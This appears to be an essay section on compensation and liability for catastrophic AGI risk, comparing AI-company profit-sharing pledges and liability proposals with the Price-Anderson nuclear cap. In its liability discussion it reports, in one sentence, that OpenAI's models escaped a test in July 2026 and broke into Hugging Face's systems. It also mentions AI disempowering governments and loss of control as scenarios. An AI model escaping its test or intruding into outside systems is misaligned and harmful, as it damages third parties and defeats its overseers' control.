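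Legislators could also protect candid estimates directly. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that owners won't be afraid to make them. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a researcher's risk estimate to prove fault, while still letting them use the test results behind it. Companies would still have to warn investors, because investors could sue them for hiding a known danger.

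## Whether sharing the benefits of AGI can compensate for the risk

People who buy Anthropic's shares accept the dangers listed in its prospectus in exchange for a chance of profit. A farmer in Peru who owns no shares still faces the worst of those dangers. AI companies and politicians have proposed ways to spread the profits more widely, and doing so could make the risk fairer to her if she got enough in return.

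### Damages, advance payment and profit sharing

The owner of a reservoir could give money to the people around it for different reasons. He could pay the miner for the damage after a flood. He could pay the miner every year for living with the danger, whether or not the reservoir burst. Or he could share the profits from selling water with everyone in the district, including people on a hill that no flood could reach.

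Fletcher's theory requires only the payment after a flood. Hurd's remark about taxing people for risks suggests the yearly payment, but Fletcher ties compensation to injury. Sharing the profits doesn't meet Fletcher's requirement, since a miner who had received cheap water for ten years would still have a claim if his mine flooded. Profit sharing fits Hansson's criterion better, because it can help make a dangerous activity work to the miner's advantage.

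Nearly all plans for sharing the benefits of AI are plans to share profits, and most of the reasons for them have little to do with risk. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists several, including easing job losses, avoiding a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag, and acknowledging the human work in the data that companies train models on. Paying people for that work does not compensate them for being put in danger.

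### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In 2019 OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and has rights to further shares.

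Suppose investors had put $10 billion into OpenAI under the 100-times cap. If OpenAI eventually returned $1 trillion, the investors would have kept all of it under the cap, whereas the nonprofit gets $260 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, but gets only $2.6 trillion with the stake. The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse if AGI makes it extremely rich.

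OpenAI's foundation is the largest American charity by assets, but it gave away only about $41 million in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.025% of its assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation began the year with $14 million and has since promised $1 billion in grants. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI.

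Anthropic's main commitment is its Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) valued the fund's shares at about $74 billion on November 23 and noted that Anthropic had set no timetable for distributing the money.

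The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, explain that this form lets the fund pay individuals, which a charity could not do in the same way. But unlike an American private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out at least 5% of its assets a year, and it can disclose less. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told them the announcement was more an intention to do something later than "an act now".

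Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. Less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the stock-market listing price. But the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money, or when. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

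About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that these shares were worth about $23 billion and would draw another $53 billion in matching gifts from the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who sees a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. But a donor who wants to do the most good will choose the people who need help most, and the farmer might not be among them, even though she is as exposed to AGI as anyone.

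### The Windfall Clause and public wealth funds

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit by contract, before they are very rich, to donate part of any enormous future profits. It comes closer than most proposals to treating such donations as payment for risk, observing that humanity at large "will have borne the risk" of the innovations that produced the money.

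Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with brackets based on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. The brackets then begin at $0.268 trillion and $2.68 trillion, and the company owes

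0.01 × (2.68 − 0.268) + 0.20 × (5 − 2.68) ≈ $0.488 trillion

or just under 10% of its profit. World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the schedule would require nothing until a company's yearly profit passed $120 billion. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs.

The clause was meant to be cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, the expected cost was $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their argument that American company law permits the clause depends on this low cost, because courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they promised it. The argument weakens as huge profits become more likely. A company valued at over $1 trillion would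 be promising far more than a start-up would have been in 2019.

A signed clause would create a legal duty, though O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could escape it through loopholes or clever accounting. They admit that taxation might be better overall. But most tax revenue is spent in the country that collects it, whereas the clause could distribute money internationally. That difference matters more to someone in Peru than the exact percentages.

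Several American proposals would give the public a stake in AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. OpenAI could also give the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of an AI system's computing capacity, rather than money, to use, sell or give away.

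Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act goes much further. It would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The fund would pay the public as its holdings grew, and the government would get voting rights and seats on company boards. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs. Companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

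Cameron (2026) puts the value of Sanders's fund at $7 trillion in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog post that opposes such funds. That is about $20,000 for each American. Shared among everyone in the world, it would be about $850 each, but the bill doesn't propose that.

### The price of a 1% risk

To see whether such sums are adequate, we need a price for the risk. Economists often infer one from what people accept for small dangers. If 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million and one of them can be expected to die. Economists then say that the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that price, exposing someone to a 1% chance of extinction costs

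0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

and exposing all 8.2 billion people costs about $820 trillion, nearly seven years of world output.

The pledges are tiny by comparison. Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion on November 23. With the founders' $112 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, the total is $423 billion, or about $52 for each person on Earth. If a life is valued at $10 million, $52 compensates a person for about a five-in-a-million risk of death. Even if the shares tripled in value, the pledges would compensate for a risk of only about 16 in a million.

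Even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 10,000, compensating people for it would cost $8.2 trillion, more than Sanders's fund would hold after taking half the equity of the companies it covers.

These figures probably understate a fair price, because the method assumes that the price of a risk rises in proportion to its size. Workers who accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not all accept $10 million to be killed. Even a 1% risk is a hundred times larger than theirs, and people demand more for each extra unit of risk as the danger grows, until many would refuse any sum.

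The method also prices only the person's own death. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects her children to outlive her, and can insure her life for their benefit. In an extinction, her children would die too. She would presumably want more money to accept that risk, if she would accept it at all.

Compensation would also be hard to fund, because if everyone in the world is exposed to the risk, there are no outsiders to pay for it. The developers' shareholders could give up everything they own and still fall far short, and taxing the public to pay the public would leave people no better off on average. AGI might eventually create enough new wealth, but people would be paid from it only after the danger had passed.

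Poorer people accept less money for the same risk, so estimates of the value of a statistical life fall with income. Incomes in Peru are around a tenth of those in the United States. If the estimates fell in proportion, the farmer's price for the 1% risk would be $10,000 instead of $100,000. A developer following these prices would find it cheapest to endanger the poorest people. Using one figure for everybody avoids this, but that figure no longer reflects what each person would accept, which was the reason for using the method.

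### Who gets paid, when, and whether anyone owes it

| Plan | Who gets paid | When | Whether anyone owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | not yet decided | no timetable | no recipient has a claim |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | not yet decided | not yet decided | no, the pledges are revocable |
| OpenAI Foundation | organisations it chooses | it already makes grants | no recipient has a claim to a grant |
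| Windfall Clause | humanity broadly | once profits pass 0.1% of world product | yes, if a company signs |
| Sanders's fund | the American public | as the holdings grow | yes, if Congress passes the bill |

None of these plans entitles the farmer to anything today. Anthropic's fund could pay her, since its reference to "specific populations" excludes nobody. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also said she expects more philanthropic support for spreading prosperity around the world. But the farmer would still have to hope to be chosen, while a person with a right to compensation doesn't depend on the injurer's choice.

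All five plans also depend on AI companies doing well, which is a serious defect in a plan for compensation. Anthropic presents this as an advantage of its fund, because the company can give away a larger share of itself as it grows. But if an Anthropic model helped cause a disaster that killed a million people, the company's shares would probably collapse just when the survivors needed the money. A reservoir owner who promised to compensate the miner with shares in the reservoir would have the same problem after a flood.

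Selling the shares early and investing in other things would reduce this weakness, and OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would partly do this by spreading the money across companies. That could protect people in a disaster confined to one developer, but not in a catastrophe that destroyed the whole economy.

### When nobody is left to compensate

Fletcher treats payment as a substitute for the security that victims have lost. Kaplan's *In Defense of Compensation* (2018) similarly describes compensation as a way to correct a wrong as far as possible when actual repair is impossible. Nobody could make or receive a payment after human extinction, so AGI developers can't rely on Fletcher's reason for letting airlines fly.

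Extinction leaves less room for compensation than an ordinary fatal accident does. Nobody can compensate a person killed by a falling aircraft part, but the airline can support her children, and a court can make it do so. While she was alive, she could take some comfort in knowing that they would be provided for. In an extinction, the children, the court and the airline would all be gone. A developer could object that if the impossibility of compensating the dead ruled out AGI development, it would also ground aircraft, which Fletcher wouldn't do. The objection does hold for someone who has no family and doesn't care what happens to her estate, since for her the two deaths are about equally beyond compensation, but most people aren't in that position.

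Survivors of a lesser catastrophe might not be compensated either. If AI systems had permanently disempowered every government, no court could order a developer to pay, and money would probably be worthless.

This makes it more valuable to spend money on reducing the risk than on paying people for it. By the same arithmetic as before, lowering the chance of extinction by just one in a million is worth

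0.000001 × 8.2 billion × $10,000,000 = $82 billion

to the people now alive. If the OpenAI Foundation achieved that with $1 billion of safety research, it would do far more for the farmer than by sending everyone 12 cents. The difficulty is that nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, so a company could claim the benefit without having produced it. And a company that pays to reduce a danger it is creating is taking a precaution, which it arguably owed anyway.

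### Whether a large enough gain makes compensation unnecessary

A better reply from defenders of AGI is that no one needs compensation for something that leaves them better off. If the expected gain from AGI is larger than the expected loss, its developers have on balance benefited people. Bostrom's argument about longer lives is the best-known version of this reply.

If the reply adds up everyone's gains, it is just the paradigm of reasonableness again. The version that counts only the farmer's own gain is much stronger. If she has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of dying immediately costs her

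0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years

or about five months of life expectancy. AGI would have to lengthen her life by only slightly more than five months, if all went well, to make up for it. A single good cancer drug might not achieve that for the average person, but AGI could plausibly produce many drugs.

If she had only a one in ten chance of getting the treatments, they would have to add about four years to her life to make the risk worth taking. Sharing the benefits could help by improving that chance, rather than by compensating her. A binding agreement to supply new medicines at cost in every country would come close to entitling her to the treatments, and could make the risk worth taking for her. Such an agreement would probably be worth more to her than $52 in shares, but none of the current pledges includes one.

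The gain also has to be compared with what she would get from a more cautious approach. Suppose two more years of safety research would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Waiting would then save her about ten weeks of life expectancy. To justify going ahead now, the developers couldn't count benefits she would receive either way. They would have to show that having the benefits two years sooner is worth more to her than those ten weeks.

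Even a good bargain can be unfair if someone else makes it for you. If a stranger took $100 from your bank account and bought you a lottery ticket with an expected value of $150, you could reasonably object, even though you would gain on average. You might feel differently if an elected government had done it, since governments often impose risks and costs on people in order to benefit them, as with compulsory vaccination. Sanders's bill would at least give the American public votes in AI companies as well as money, but Peruvians would get neither.

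## Liability caps and state backing for nuclear power

Unlike the farmer in Peru, people who live near an American nuclear power station have a legal claim to compensation from a fund of up to $16.3 billion if an accident harms them. But the law behind the fund, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, also limits what the nuclear industry has to pay. It therefore protects the neighbours from only part of a one-sided risk.

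### Why Congress stepped in

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the companies said they would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Insurers would not cover the full risk at any price the companies could pay, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, operators had to cover the first $60 million of damage, the government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody was liable for damage above that $560 million total.

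Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act for a ten-year term and has kept renewing it. The latest extension, in 2024, lets the government bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of coverage.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | private insurers | $500 million per site |
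| Industry pool | owners of all 95 covered reactors | up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | the same owners | up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above the cap | whoever Congress decides | no amount promised |

The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second layer is a promise by reactor owners to pay after an accident, up to $24.7 million per reactor a year. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait more than six years for all of that money.

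The reactor owners impose reciprocal risks on one another, as Fletcher's drivers do, because each might have to pay for another's accident. The reactors' neighbours are not part of this exchange. They can't insure themselves against losses above the cap, because every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents.

### The residents' case against the cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and forty people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued the federal regulator and Duke Power, which was building the plants. They asked the court to declare the liability cap unconstitutional. They argued that the plants would not exist without it, and that after an accident the cap could deprive them of their property without proper compensation.

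The federal trial judge, James McMillan, agreed with them in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). He found that Duke probably couldn't finish or run the plants without the Act, and that a bad accident could cost many times the $560 million limit. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies*, a comment on the ruling, cites a government-sponsored forecast of $1.7 billion in damage from a major accident at a fairly small reactor. With that much damage, the victims would have recovered at most a third of their losses.

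Much of McMillan's reasoning resembles Fletcher's. The defendants said that victims gained something in return for the cap, because operators gave up legal defences such as the absence of negligence. McMillan answered that this was worth very little, because North Carolina's courts already applied *Rylands v. Fletcher* to blasting and he saw every reason to apply it to reactors. He also rejected a comparison with airlines, whose liability to passengers was limited by treaty, because a passenger can stay at home while the neighbour of a nuclear plant "has no option at all". In his view the Act benefited the whole of society but left the losses with whoever happened to live under the fallout. A pool funded by all the operators, or the federal treasury, could have paid instead.

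The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). No justice dissented, though three of the nine would have decided the case without ruling on the cap. The majority treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which is constitutional unless it is arbitrary or irrational. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and a limit on liability was a rational way to encourage them.

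The Court thought an accident costing more than $560 million extremely unlikely, and noted that Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened. It added that without the Act, a power company might soon run out of money to pay victims, whereas the Act guaranteed a fund and spared them from proving fault. McMillan had worried that a cap would make operators careless. The Court replied that federal licensing was as strict as before, and that the company would probably suffer the largest losses itself.

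This ruling decided only that Congress could rationally choose the cap. Showing that is much easier than showing the cap was fair to the neighbours. The Court was right that a limited claim on a fund can be worth more than an unlimited claim on a bankrupt company. But this supports requiring a fund, not capping liability, because Congress could have required a fund and still left the operator liable for any damage it didn't cover.

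A huge accident can be extremely unlikely even if nobody will build a reactor without protection from its cost. There is some tension between these claims, but they are compatible because a company can't survive a loss larger than everything it owns, however rare the loss is. Investors still take the danger seriously. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Japanese lenders were holding up a project for new American reactors because they feared having to pay for a meltdown. The US government had promised only verbally that they wouldn't have to.

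### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Many other countries follow either the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. Both treaties make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance. They set minimum amounts of liability, and *Nuclear Liability* explains that governments can set higher amounts and often add public money. The minimum under the revised Paris Convention is €700 million, far less than the American fund.

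Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability for accident damage, but before 2011 it required the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to have only ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi plant, or about $1.5 billion at the time. Damages to the public from the 2011 accident have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

Because TEPCO's liability was unlimited, victims kept their full legal claims, but the company could not raise that much money. The Japanese government set up a body to advance it the funds, and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying the money over many years, and electricity users are bearing much of the cost through their bills.

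US law would cap liability at $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima. If the accident did $90 billion of damage, Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion.

### What the cap leaves with the neighbours

A householder does nothing to endanger the reactor down the road, so Fletcher's theory would entitle her to full compensation. Fletcher would accept public help for the operator as long as she could still claim the full amount. Japan's system is closer to this than the American one, which caps her claim and promises only that Congress will consider the matter.

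The cap is also a subsidy, since operators don't have to insure against losses above it. Its value depends on the probability of a very large accident. Suppose such an accident would cost $90 billion and the fund would pay $16.3 billion. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor, the uncovered loss is worth

1/100,000 × ($90 billion − $16.3 billion) = $737,000

per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the figure is about $7.4 million. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate in 2008, about $600,000, was near the lower of these. Both are small beside the value of the electricity that a large reactor sells, so the subsidy is probably not what makes nuclear power affordable in an average year. For a family that lost its home and received a fraction of its value, the average would be little comfort.

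Some newer designs would get more government help because reactors below 100 megawatts don't belong to the industry pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six small reactors, which would need no more than $74 million of insurance under the rules in force in early 2025. The government would pay for damage above that, up to a limit of $560 million, the same as in 1957.

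The Act's supporters reply that it compensates victims reliably and faster than ordinary lawsuits would. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island partly supports this. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But litigation continued until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, so the second layer wasn't needed, and no American accident since has required it.

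Supporters can also say that the neighbours use the electricity. If cheap, reliable power makes them better off even after allowing for the risk, the plant may meet Hansson's criterion. This is a good reason to let the plant run, but it doesn't explain why the people nearest to it should bear the losses above the cap when everyone on the grid shares the benefit.

### Insurers and AI

Like power companies in the 1950s, AI companies now have trouble buying enough insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI has been able to buy only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Insurers can afford a large claim from one customer, but are more afraid of a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims on the same day.

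Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks altogether. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim just because the person suing alleged that it used AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between losses that insurers expressly cover, losses they exclude, and losses that older policies cover implicitly because nobody thought to mention AI when writing them.

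CSIS acknowledges that the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and specialist insurers have begun to sell cover of up to $50 million. Nuclear history gives their view some support, since insurers refused to cover reactors fully in 1957 and American reactors have since done far less damage to the public than the insurers feared. An insurer's refusal shows that it can't price a risk confidently, but the risk may still be low.

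Developers have meanwhile limited their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms allow a business customer to recover no more than it paid in the previous twelve months. Such terms can't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. OpenAI had no contract with Hugging Face, another AI company, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A developer needs a law to cap what it owes to outsiders like Hugging Face or the farmer in Peru.

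### Proposals to cap, pool or extend liability

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give developers some of this protection for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. This is a worse deal for victims than Price-Anderson, which caps nuclear operators' liability in exchange for their paying without proof of fault. Under the Illinois bill, an AI developer could avoid liability altogether for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness. The bill would also make the executives' published risk estimates more important, since they are evidence of recklessness.

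The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, takes the opposite approach. It declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which would settle a question that courts might otherwise take years to decide. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, with no cap on damages, and a victim could recover the whole loss from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model. These rules closely fit Fletcher's argument. But the bill requires neither insurance nor a fund, so victims would have the same difficulty as in Japan if the damage exceeded what the developers could pay.

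CSIS prefers a middle course, in which developers would carry private insurance, the industry would share a second layer, and the government would back both. It cites a July 2026 report by insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, which suggests about $500 million for the first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster, about a tenth of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. They could afford that, but it might not be enough. The same report describes a severe scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

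Other measures would reward companies for submitting to inspection. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state license independent organisations to check AI systems, and gives their findings weight in later lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a developer is not liable for the kinds of harm an inspector had checked for. CSIS favours this model. The nonprofit Fathom developed the model and sponsored CSIS's research. A federal draft would require audits of large developers twice a year and shield the auditors from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

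### Where the nuclear model fails

The industry pool is the part of Price-Anderson most worth copying. Frontier AI has few developers, and they are easy to identify. Because they would all have to pay for an accident, each would have a reason to object if another took reckless risks. A legal duty to pay into the pool would also protect victims better than the companies' voluntary pledges do.

The cap is harder to transfer to AI, because the Supreme Court's defence of it relied on federal licensing to keep operators careful. Congress has not created a comparable licensing system for AI. Without one, a cap would remove one of the few financial reasons for caution.

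It would also be harder to decide when the fund should pay. A meltdown happens at a known reactor, but a faulty model could harm people through thousands of businesses in dozens of countries, and lawyers could spend years disputing whether those harms were one accident or many. Many of the victims would be foreigners. The nuclear conventions let people in other member countries claim on the operator's insurance, but AI has no such treaty, so a victim in Peru would have to hope for help from the US Congress, whose members she can't vote for.

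The greatest difficulty is the size of the possible losses. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover in the billions by 2030, but it treats catastrophes such as a loss of control over AI separately from ordinary claims. If an AI disaster killed a million people, and each death again counted as a loss of $10 million, the total would be $10 trillion. That is about 600 times the American nuclear fund and roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of that total, even if its shares kept their value. The government could cover the rest only by taxing the survivors or borrowing from them for decades.

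Liability, whether capped or unlimited, would give a developer no financial reason to avoid extinction, because nobody could collect afterwards. A government that promised to cover the loss would never have to pay either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor, and it doesn't rely on the fund to make reactors safe. A similar power over AI would protect the farmer better than any promise of payment.
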